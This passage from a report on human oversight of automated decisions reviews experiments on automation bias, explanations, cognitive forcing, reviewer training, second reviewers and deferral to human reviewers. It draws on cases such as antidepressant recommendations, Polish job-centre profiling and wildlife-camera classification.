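Professionals did no better in a medical version of the test. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each saw five cases without advice and 12 with a recommendation, a third of which were wrong. An expert panel had scored every drug for each patient from 0 (a poor choice) to 1 (the best). The clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice and 0.356 with it, although they would have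 averaged 0.667 by always following the recommendations.

Wrong recommendations lowered the clinicians' average to 0.299. It fell furthest, to 0.262, when the system listed four features of the patient's history that had supposedly led to its choice. Only this type of explanation put clinicians significantly below their unaided score, though the differences between types were too small to be conclusive. Explanations also had no significant effect when the recommendations were correct, so they did not reduce wrong rejections.

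Favourable studies sometimes omit cases in which the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so a participant who accepted everything without reading it would have got a perfect score.

### The cost of checking an answer

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) reports a set of maze experiments that found a case where explanations do work. The paper's premise is that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. If using an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem alone, they have no new reason to check, and many will accept the answer.

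Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggestion, and the other half also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

The drawn route made no detectable difference in small or medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions. Their overall accuracy also rose, so they were not just rejecting more suggestions indiscriminately. Following a line to see whether it hits a wall is fairly quick compared with solving such a maze alone.

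The next experiment gave people the same information in a more awkward form, with the route written out as "left, up, right" and so on. They then accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation. In an extreme version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

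This account explains the earlier failures well. Highlighted words do not show whether a review is positive overall, so a careful person must still read it. A list of facts from a patient's history does not show which drug will work best. A route through a maze, by contrast, contains everything needed to test it. However, the researchers made the test easy by giving every wrong explanation a visible flaw. A real system may give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer.

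For a benefits office, the results favour software that takes the caseworker straight to the evidence. A flag might open the pay slip at the line that contradicts the declared income, so the caseworker could confirm or dismiss the flag in seconds. Software cannot do this for a prediction such as a reoffending score, because there is no equivalent document to check it against.

Interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow, help in a different way. Some add up a separate contribution from each factor, and experts can inspect each one. Bansal and colleagues mention a healthcare model of this kind that linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Medical experts could see that the pattern was spurious. Finding a flaw like this, which affects many patients, is systemic oversight in Gaube and colleagues' sense. The example is weaker evidence that a doctor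 would recognise a wrong score for a single patient.

### Explanations in newer medical tests

Recent studies of AI in medicine have not overturned the older results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with its predictions. Adding a map of the image areas that had influenced the AI raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

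Language models can give their reasons in ordinary prose, which might be easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from scans and a short description. The first group had no AI. GPT-4 gave the second a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, and the fourth step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

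Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy compared with having no AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

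Their figures on wrong diagnoses give that conclusion little support. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the answer alone. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it did not (75%). Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after one statistical adjustment for this difference, but not when the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. That narrower comparison excluded many of the cases where AI could have made a difference. The format may therefore have helped, but probably not by exposing wrong diagnoses.

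The list of five possible diagnoses clearly made results worse on this measure. When the model's first choice and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis 80% of the time. The design had seemed sensible because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one idea too early.

### Showing how confident the system is

Reviewers can use a confidence score to decide where to look harder. The EDPS recommends that systems provide one, together with a clear rationale for each decision. Gaube and colleagues say that explanations and information about uncertainty may be prerequisites for effective oversight.

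Bansal and colleagues' review tasks illustrate the potential benefit. In each, the AI got eight of 50 reviews wrong, and seven of those errors were in the half where it was less confident. The reviewer from the earlier break-even example, with a hit rate of 40% and a false override rate of 5%, would on average correct 2.8 errors and introduce 0.9 in that half, a net improvement. In the more confident half, they would correct 0.4 and introduce 1.2, making the results worse overall.

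Showing users the AI's confidence scores works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that outputs with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The raw scores were not, so the researchers had to adjust them before the experiment. Users also have to interpret the scores sensibly. Some participants described a cut-off above which they trusted the AI, usually between 80% and 100%, though one or more set it as low as 65%. Users who follow such a rule will miss any errors the AI makes with confidence above their cut-off.

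There is little evidence that people catch more errors when they see the AI's confidence score. In an experiment on beer reviews, people who saw a recommendation and a confidence score were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. But nobody saw recommendations without the score, so the benefit of the score itself is unknown. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) more directly compared people who saw an explanation with people who also saw a confidence score whenever the AI was unsure, and found no significant difference in their results. Designers can also use confidence scores for a different remedy, deciding which cases a person reviews.

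### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means designing a process so that people must think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested it because explanations don't help people who don't engage with them.

In the study, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a lower-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the plain versions, the suggestion appeared immediately. The three forcing versions made people click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer before seeing it and then decide whether to change their answer.

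The table gives the results for picking the right ingredient. The figures for cases where the AI was right are approximations calculated from the published averages.

| | No AI | Plain AI | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong suggestion | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

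Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected. But people with no AI did far better on those questions, so forcing only partly undid the harm caused by wrong suggestions. Overall accuracy barely changed and stayed well below the AI's 75%.

The bottom row suggests that people who had to think rejected more good suggestions as well as more bad ones, which offset the gain. The five-point difference in good suggestions rejected is small enough to be chance. If it is real, forcing improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than about 21% of cases, and at an error rate of 5% it would lower accuracy by nearly four percentage points. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

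A later variant gives people only part of an explanation and leaves them to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) compared partial explanations with full ones and with none, among 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on the AI. People can easily check the answers to both tasks themselves, so the result may not apply to predictions about people.

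### Judging first

Asking for the reviewer's own judgement before showing the machine's is meant to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stick close to the first answer one sees. Bansal and colleagues warn that showing the machine's answer at the start, perhaps over the text a person is reading, makes independent reasoning almost impossible. They found some sign of this in their experiment's law task, where the AI's advice sat in a separate panel and people more often used it to check an answer they had already reached.

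The answer-first version of the meal experiment did not differ significantly from the 30-second wait or the button, so it is unclear whether the order mattered or just the extra thought. Agudo and colleagues' experiments on judging defendants are closer to the decisions at issue here because they varied when the advice appeared. Wrong advice reduced accuracy most when participants saw it before giving their own judgement.

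Neither set of experiments shows that a reviewer and machine together are more accurate than the machine alone when the reviewer judges first. Bansal and colleagues say the same of earlier trials in which people answered before seeing the AI's prediction. A reviewer who has committed to an answer may also be reluctant to give it up when the machine is right.

Unlike the other devices, the method leaves a record. An agency can compare the reviewer's first answer with the final one and, once it knows the correct answer, count how often reviewers abandoned a correct judgement after seeing the software's output. But the reviewer must do the whole task unaided, which removes most of the time saving that led the agency to automate it. Using the method on only a sample of cases would take less time and would still show how strongly the software influences reviewers.

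### Slower work and reluctant users

A 30-second wait on each of 10,000 decisions adds up to 83 hours, about two working weeks for one person. A manager with a backlog will be tempted to remove the wait.

Users may also want it removed. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A satisfaction survey, which is similar to what Li and colleagues used, could therefore lead an organisation to choose the wrong interface.

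The benefits of forcing were also uneven, though less so than summaries of the study tend to suggest. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by how much they enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient, raising success from 8% to 29% among those who enjoy such thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest. For the complete answer, including the best replacement, only the first group improved significantly, from 2% to 11%. This group also disliked forcing more. Familiarity with the technology does not guarantee good use either. In the antidepressant study, clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, against 34% of those with no familiarity, and greater familiarity was associated with less accurate choices.

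Motivation probably matters more in a job than in an experiment. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak or to concentrate on borderline marks. When they designed their own interfaces, they wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI had reached its marks, make a real contribution to the result, and have contact with other reviewers. The researchers turned these wishes into 12 design considerations but have not tested whether the resulting interfaces help reviewers catch more errors.

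The largest gap in the evidence concerns long-term use. Participants typically spent 13 to 20 minutes on the online experiments with reviews, law questions, meals and mazes. A delay or a blue line that stands out at first may become routine after months of use, and people could learn to click through a forced question as they do through cookie notices. The AI in these experiments was also wrong in 16% to 35% of cases, so participants saw errors often. A reviewer whose system errs once in 50 cases gets much less practice at spotting errors.

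Langer and colleagues discuss comparing interfaces for the same oversight task by measuring error detection, overrides and long-term performance. An employer could do this during normal work by giving two groups of staff different screens for several months and checking a random sample of their decisions against independently established answers.

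## Do training, time and second reviewers make checking more reliable?

Training, time and second reviewers can make checking more reliable, but usually only partly, and much depends on how an employer treats staff who disagree with the software. Training makes people check more of the software's output, but not all of it. A second reviewer adds little if both people rely on the same output. Staff in Poland's job centres were allowed to override the software but had many practical reasons not to.

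### Why Polish job centres seldom overrode the computer

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles according to how employable they seemed. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) describes how the software assigned a profile by scoring 24 items. Eight of these, such as age, education and length of unemployment, came from the job centre's records. A counsellor supplied the other 16 by interviewing the person and picking from fixed lists of answers. About a third of people were given the third profile, which excluded them from most training and job schemes, and job centres had little else to offer them.

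Counsellors could change the profile. According to the labour ministry, they did so in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once.

The low override rate is a concern because the software had serious flaws. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that its data on unemployed people were unreliable and that its designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to their analysis. These findings don't show how many profiles were wrong. But even if every change counsellors made was right, they corrected no more than 11.6% of the errors if 5% of profiles were wrong, and less than 3% if 20% were.

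Blind trust is unlikely to be the main reason job centre staff were reluctant to override the profiling tool. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites a government evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that staff criticised the tool but were still reluctant to override it, and they point to policy and organisational causes.

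One cause was workload. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. That December, the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

Another obstacle to overriding the profile was the effort and scrutiny involved. A counsellor who accepted the profile had nothing more to do, while one who changed it had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect. The screen displayed a reminder, highlighted in green, that the system recorded all changes. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned their decision. In many offices, staff treated the computer's result as final, while in others it was one part of a wider assessment.

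The guidance was also poor. Training materials told counsellors that they could change the result when they sensed a mismatch between a claimant's attitude and answers, which directed their suspicion at the claimant rather than the software. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) adds that the legal text and the software differed on some points, including the rules for changing a profile.

Counsellors still used their judgement, but mostly where nobody could see it. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work had no entry for homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor recorded homelessness as "too much competition" if the person only lacked an address, and as poor job-search skills if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. The software logged overrides but not choices like these, so discouraging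 overrides left counsellors' discretion in place and made it harder to check.

### Training people on the system's failures

Some reviewers know very little about the system they check. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), which summarises interviews by the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that some staff in German lending did not know whether their system followed fixed rules or used AI, or what its limits were. HIIG warns that such staff may accept recommendations uncritically or question them too much. It recommends regular training, as the European Data Protection Supervisor does for radiologists, but neither tests whether training works.

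Most of the experimental evidence comes from simulated cockpits and control rooms. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who encountered wrong diagnoses during training later looked up more information before accepting the aid's advice, but they still didn't check everything they needed to.

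It is less certain how long such an effect lasts. In *Experience of Automation Failures in Training* (2016), Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell trained 45 people on a similar simulation and tested them a week later. Depending on the group, the automation used in training worked perfectly, misdiagnosed faults or missed them. The groups finished training with different levels of trust, but the differences disappeared during the test. People who had trained with automation that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, so experience of one kind of failure apparently did not prepare them for the other.

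Explaining automation bias to people has also had mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that such training made people less likely to follow a wrong instruction in a simulated flight task, but no better at noticing events the automation had failed to report. Benefits office staff would have the same difficulty noticing a claimant whom the software should have flagged but didn't.

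Training for caseworkers could mix real errors from the office's own software, such as a misread pay slip, with correct outputs so that caseworkers learn to tell them apart. Trainers need to replace the examples whenever the software changes. The method is weaker for predictions, because a trainer can show that a score is unreliable for a certain group but usually cannot show that it was wrong about a particular person.

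Reviewers also need to stay good at the underlying job. AUTO-WELF, a research project on welfare automation in eight European countries, reports in *Getting people involved in welfare automation* (2025) that many caseworkers feel they are losing knowledge of their own field as automated systems arrive. Regular practice on cases without the software might restore this knowledge, though a course on the software's weaknesses would not. Such practice would also give newer staff some of the experience that seems to have helped the call screeners in Pennsylvania.

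### Planted errors

Airports give baggage screeners practice during normal work by using threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners don't know in advance which threats are fake. Whether they catch or miss a fake one, they immediately get a message saying what it was. Screeners therefore see far more threats than they would in real luggage, and the airport gets a record of how many each screener catches.

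People are more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies that failed. One that worked was a short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback. People then kept up better habits while targets were rare and they received no feedback.

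The effect on real weapons is hard to measure because screeners meet so few. In the laboratory, rarity changed how readily people reported a target but not how well they could tell targets from other objects. More detections may therefore come with more false alarms, which at an airport means opening more bags. In a benefits office, false alarms could lead reviewers to change more correct decisions, unless they respond to a suspicious case by first looking into it further.

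An agency can plant errors only where it knows the right answer. It could put a false income figure into a copy of a closed file and see whether the caseworker notices, as long as it removes the file before anyone acts on it. It could not do this with a reoffending score, because the right score isn't known. Even for files, the airport results are suggestive at best, because visual search is a quick task with a definite answer.

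Planted errors may be more useful for measurement than for training. Few employers know their reviewers' hit rates, and planting errors is a fairly cheap way to estimate them, though it takes many cases. With 100 planted errors, a reviewer whose true hit rate is 40% would usually score between 30% and 50%, so small differences between reviewers could easily be due to chance. Employers would also have to include cases they know were decided correctly. Otherwise they couldn't measure how often reviewers override correct decisions, and might reward someone who rejects everything.

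### When a second reviewer helps

Banks and public offices often require two people to approve an important decision, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. Suppose each reviewer catches 40% of a system's errors. If their misses are independent, the second catches 40% of the 60% that the first missed, which adds 24% for a total of 64%. If the second catches only 10% of what the first missed, the total is 46%. If both defer to the same output, the total stays near 40%.

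It is hard to make two reviewers independent because they usually read the same file and recommendation, so a misleading document will mislead them both. A second reviewer who also sees the first one's approval has another reason to agree.

Even if the two reviewers are fully independent, the result depends on how the organisation combines their opinions. The table continues the earlier example, in which a system makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions and each reviewer catches 40% of errors but wrongly changes 5% of correct decisions. It assumes that the reviewers' wrong changes are independent too.

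| | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| One reviewer | 200 | 475 | 775 |
| Two, and either can override | 320 | 926 | 1,106 |
| Two, and both must agree to override | 80 | 24 | 444 |
| Two, and a third settles disagreements | 176 | 69 | 393 |

If either person can override the system, detection rises to 64%, but total errors more than double compared with no review. Requiring both to agree before overriding catches only 16% of errors, yet leaves fewer errors than the system alone. Sending disagreements to a third reviewer works best here, though that person would have to decide roughly 1,140 cases. An agency that cares far more about missed errors than new ones might still prefer to let either person override, perhaps where a wrong refusal leaves a family without food.

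Experiments give little reason to expect a second reviewer to catch errors independently of the first. In Skitka and colleagues' flight task, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation failed to report, and as likely to follow it when it was wrong. Having a second person can also make the first try less hard, which psychologists call social loafing. In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated process in a simulated control room. Those who were told that a colleague was cross-checking the process checked it less than those who thought they were the only safeguard.

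The same thing may happen when the colleague is a machine. In *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half believed that a robot had already inspected the boards. Late in the session, the robot began to miss defects. People working with the robot found 3.3 of these on average, while people working without it found 4.2. Both groups had looked over nearly the whole of each board, so they would have seemed equally diligent to a manager watching them.

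These are simulations of industrial work, in which an item either has a defect or does not. Two caseworkers may disagree about a claimant's circumstances without either being wrong, and a second opinion can then be valuable because it exposes the disagreement. To make the second review more independent, an office could hide the first reviewer's conclusion or give the second reviewer a different source, such as a telephone call to the claimant. The extra reviewer also needs some power. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, it set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

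### Time for each case

Polish counsellors had only five minutes to conduct the interview and examine the profile, so they could not have examined many profiles properly. Most other remedies work only if reviewers have more time, which is expensive. Even at five minutes each, 10,000 reviews take 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks for one person. Reviewing a random tenth of the cases for 20 minutes each would take 333 hours, but nobody would review the other 9,000.

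Giving reviewers more time doesn't guarantee that they check more carefully, as the circuit-board inspectors show. More time also helps little if reviewers have nothing to consult, and they need to know how to use it. In the marking exercise by Faas and colleagues, one participant knew that the task was to oversee the AI but slipped back into ordinary marking, and blamed the layout of the answers.

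Some participants suggested concentrating on the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, but the errors are probably elsewhere. So if reviewers choose their own cases, the employer needs to tell them what the selection is for.

A clear purpose may also make the work more bearable. Several participants reported feeling bored, tired or useless, but one who set out to save students from failing through an AI error had a better experience than the others. However, this participant thought that AI errors that gave students too many points did them no harm, and another felt bad about taking points away. Reviewers who feel this way may correct only the errors that lower scores. This is harmless in some settings, but it is a serious fault when, for example, people are competing for a limited number of places.

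Automation may not free up time for careful review. AUTO-WELF found that it often brings caseworkers additional tasks and stress. An agency counts the same hours twice if it claims staff savings when it buys a system and then relies on the same staff to review the system's decisions carefully.

### Incentives and the freedom to disagree

People respond to what their employer rewards, as Robodebt's processing targets showed. Poland's job centres could earn extra money, which they could pass on to staff as bonuses, if more of the people they helped found work. Staff earned no bonus for noticing that the software had put someone in the wrong profile. One manager told researchers about encouraging staff to give training to motivated people in the first profile, who needed it least, because this raised the office's results.

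Holding reviewers accountable for accuracy can make their checks more reliable. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation-related errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Polish counsellors, by contrast, had to answer mainly for departing from the software, which encouraged them to agree with it whether or not it was right.

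The EDPS notes that people may hold back from overriding a system in case it later turns out to have been right. A reviewer who expects equal blame for a wrong override and a wrong acceptance has reason to override whenever the output is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brings three times as much blame, the reviewer needs to be more than 75% sure that the output is wrong.

Fear of blame can also make reviewers more cautious. LendingClub, an American online lender, randomly selects some borrowers for human verification. *Second Opinions* compares borrowers with identical observable credit profiles and finds that those selected paid significantly higher interest. The reviewers' changes helped predict defaults beyond what the AI had predicted, so the reviewers seem to have recognised risks that it missed. This is some of the better evidence that people can improve a lending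 decision. But the study also suggests that some of the increase may reflect caution, including reviewers' concern for their own position. Lenders are more likely to notice a default than an overcharged borrower.

The German banks that HIIG studied divide authority differently. A traffic-light system approves green applications and rejects red ones, and risk analysts decide the yellow ones. Front-desk staff can see the scores but cannot decide green or red cases, although they can pass on an unusual application. One adviser had assumed that parents on parental leave could not get a mortgage, until a colleague said that one such application was reasonable and should go through manually. Analysts have real power over the cases they receive, but an applicant wrongly given a red light depends on someone at the front desk knowing that an exception is possible.

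Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Crediting Humans*, the academic study behind this fieldwork, that people in such a process should not be liable unless they can influence the outcome. They also propose recognising the handling of special cases as a separate role, so that departing from the standard result would be part of somebody's job instead of something a junior employee must find the courage to do.

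Overriding should still take some effort. Having to write a reason may prevent some careless overrides, and it leaves a record the office can learn from. In Poland, the problem was that staff had to give a reason only when they disagreed. An employer could also ask staff to explain a random sample of acceptances, and could promise not to discipline anyone for an honest override that proves wrong. The Polish case makes both measures plausible, but no job centre there tried them before the government abolished profiling.

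## Can the machine be built to hand over the cases it gets wrong?

The machine can be built to hand over only some of the cases it gets wrong. Software can often detect that a case is doubtful and defer it to a person, but errors it makes with high confidence do not trigger a deferral. Deferral makes the reviewer's job more sensible, because errors are common among the deferred cases. It also leaves people with whatever the designers could not automate, as Bainbridge warned. The result therefore depends on how well people handle the hard cases, which researchers have only recently begun to test.

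### Deciding only above a threshold

The oldest method is abstention, in which the system decides a case only when its confidence passes a threshold. It goes back to work by C. K. Chow in 1970, which Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, summarise as a comparison of costs. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1 and handing a case over costs a fixed amount, c. If the system is right with probability p, deciding has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system should therefore decide only if

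p > 1 − c

If a wrong decision costs an agency €500 and a review costs €50, c is 0.1, and the system should decide only the cases in which its confidence is above 90%. An agency can also start from the number of cases its staff can handle and set the threshold to match. The traffic-light system in German banks, which leaves yellow applications to risk analysts, is similar.

Suppose a model gets 920 of 1,000 cases right. It gets only 140 right among the 200 in which it is least confident, and 780 among the other 800. The agency lets the model decide those 800 and gives the other 200 to a person.

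| Who decides the 200 doubtful cases | Right out of 200 | Right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 140 | 920 |
| A person who gets 85% right | 170 | 950 |
| A person who anchors on the model's answer and gets 75% right | 150 | 930 |
| A person who gets 65% right | 130 | 910 |

Handing over the cases helps only if the person gets more than 70% of them right. A caseworker who is right 95% of the time on ordinary files could still fall below that on the unusual files the machine hands over. Showing the person the model's answer can also remove most of the benefit. In the example, anchoring on that answer eliminates 20 of the 30 extra correct decisions.

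The time saving is more certain. Staff who have four minutes for each of 1,000 files would have 20 minutes for each file if they reviewed only 200. But 20 of the model's 80 errors are in cases it does not hand over, so even a perfect reviewer could raise the number of correct decisions only to 980.

### Comparing the machine with the person

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every case handed over, although people are better at some cases than others. Both the software and the radiologist may misread a blurred scan, for example. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that people may be just as inaccurate as the model on some of the cases it is least certain about. It may then be better to give people cases where the model is more certain but they are more accurate than it is.

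Learning to defer is a method that takes this into account. The system estimates its own chance of being right and the person's chance, then gives the case to whichever is higher. Mozannar and Sontag prove that this rule minimises errors, and their framework also allows for the cost of the person's time. The system defers if

P(person correct | x) − c(x) > the model's highest class probability

Here x is the information the system has about the case, and c(x) is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. The model's highest class probability is the probability it gives to the answer it rates most likely.

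If the model is 60% sure about an application and the caseworker has only a 55% chance of getting it right, the model should decide, even though it is unsure. If the model is 85% sure about another application and the caseworker has a 97% chance of getting it right, the caseworker should decide, because subtracting a penalty of 0.05 for the review still leaves 0.92, which is more than 0.85. An abstention threshold of 80% would wrongly send the first application to the caseworker and leave the second with the model.

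Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the model's list of possible answers and train it on past cases, each with the correct answer and the answer a person gave. Training raises the model's score for the correct answer in every case, and its score for "defer" in the cases the person got right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the rule above.

Training the model and the deferral rule together can matter when the model is too simple to learn everything. Mozannar and Sontag give an invented example with two groups of people, in which an expert judges the larger group perfectly. A simple model trained to fit both groups handles neither well. If it is trained with the deferral rule, it can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. This is efficient, but a public agency might struggle to justify giving one group a human decision-maker and the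 other a machine.

Review capacity complicates the rule further. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system whose deferred cases wait in a queue, and counts both the wait and the review against deferring. A case worth deferring when the queue is empty may not be worth deferring when 50 others are waiting. The system also learns as it goes, but only from the cases it defers, because it gets human feedback only on those.

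### Giving the person a shortlist

When a decision has many possible outcomes, the system can rule some out and leave the person to choose among the rest, which are called a prediction set. Conformal prediction is a technique for deciding how many options to keep. The designer takes, say, 1,000 past cases with known answers and checks how highly the model scored the right answer in each. The cut-off is the score that the right answer reached in 90% of those cases. For a new case, the system lists every option that reaches the cut-off. If the new cases resemble the old ones, the list will include the right answer about 90% of the time.

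Conformal prediction usually lists one option for a clear case and several for a doubtful one, so the length of the list can also help decide who should handle the case. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses the method to distribute cases among several experts without training a separate deferral model.

Prediction sets add little to decisions with only two outcomes, such as granting or refusing a benefit. In a doubtful case the set contains both options, which is the same as abstaining. The 90% is also an average, so the set could include the right answer nearly always for common cases and only half the time for rare ones. When the right answer is missing, the set steers the person away from it. The radiologists who did badly with GPT-4's five possible diagnoses are a warning, although nobody had calibrated that list this way.

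### Operating limits and a safe stop

Confidence is a poor guide when a case is unlike anything in the training data, because the model can report high confidence in a wrong answer. Designers can therefore also set operating limits, explicit conditions under which the system must not decide. For example, a benefits system might have to stop when a document is missing or when the applicant has a type of income that the designers never considered.

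The EDPS warns against assuming that software will hand over such cases by itself. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built a way for it to pass the case to a person. The EDPS recommends guardrails that halt or change the system's actions when it meets conditions it can't handle, and that clearly tell the user. In one of its examples, a welfare system alerts a person when income records conflict with what a claimant has declared, whereas Robodebt treated similar conflicts as grounds for a debt notice.

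Stopping an automated decision is safe only if nothing harmful happens while the case waits for a person. For a benefits office, that could mean continuing to pay until a caseworker has looked at the file. If the system suspends the payment instead, the claimant goes without money because the system could not decide the case. A benefits file can wait a few days, but a driver may have only seconds to take over a car. Gaube and colleagues note that a person needs enough awareness of the situation to take control safely. The system should therefore pass on the file and its reason for stopping, not just an alert.

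### Does deferral work with real people?

Researchers have mostly tested deferral by simulation. They take answers that people gave earlier, without any AI involved, and calculate what would have happened if the system had handed certain cases to those people. This assumes that people answer a deferred case as they would any other.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested the whole arrangement in an online fact-checking experiment. About 2,000 Americans judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could search the internet. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated its estimates. Each participant worked under five arrangements. The table also includes full automation for comparison.

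| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between the AI and people worked better than having people review everything, and it took about 20 seconds of their time per statement on average instead of 45. People added value where the AI was unsure. When its estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time. When it was confident, they did worse than if they had followed it, mainly because they overrated their own information. The fifth arrangement in the test, which showed people a three-level version of the AI's estimate, did about as well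 as showing them the full estimate when they decided every case.

The gain over full automation was only 1.6 percentage points, and better models may remove it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best design would still give people a substantial but much smaller share of the statements, with almost the same accuracy as full automation. This estimate is projected from the earlier participants' behaviour, on a task where people and the model both work from public facts. A caseworker who can telephone the claimant can get information that a better model would not supply.

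*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they themselves knew, although the two overlapped.

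### Telling people that the machine has deferred

A system can pass a case to a reviewer with or without a note that it was unsure. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, where the task was to decide whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Their system passed only about 1% of photographs to reviewers, which they estimated would cut a month's checking from as much as 302 hours to about three.

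Bondi and colleagues then showed 198 people 80 of the deferred photographs, half of which the model had misclassified. Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they saw only the photograph, and 61.9% when they also saw a message that the model had deferred. The researchers think the message may have made people concentrate harder. Showing the model's answer lowered accuracy overall. On photographs the model had misclassified, people who saw its answer without the deferral message were right 41.9% of the time, compared with about 51% in the other conditions.

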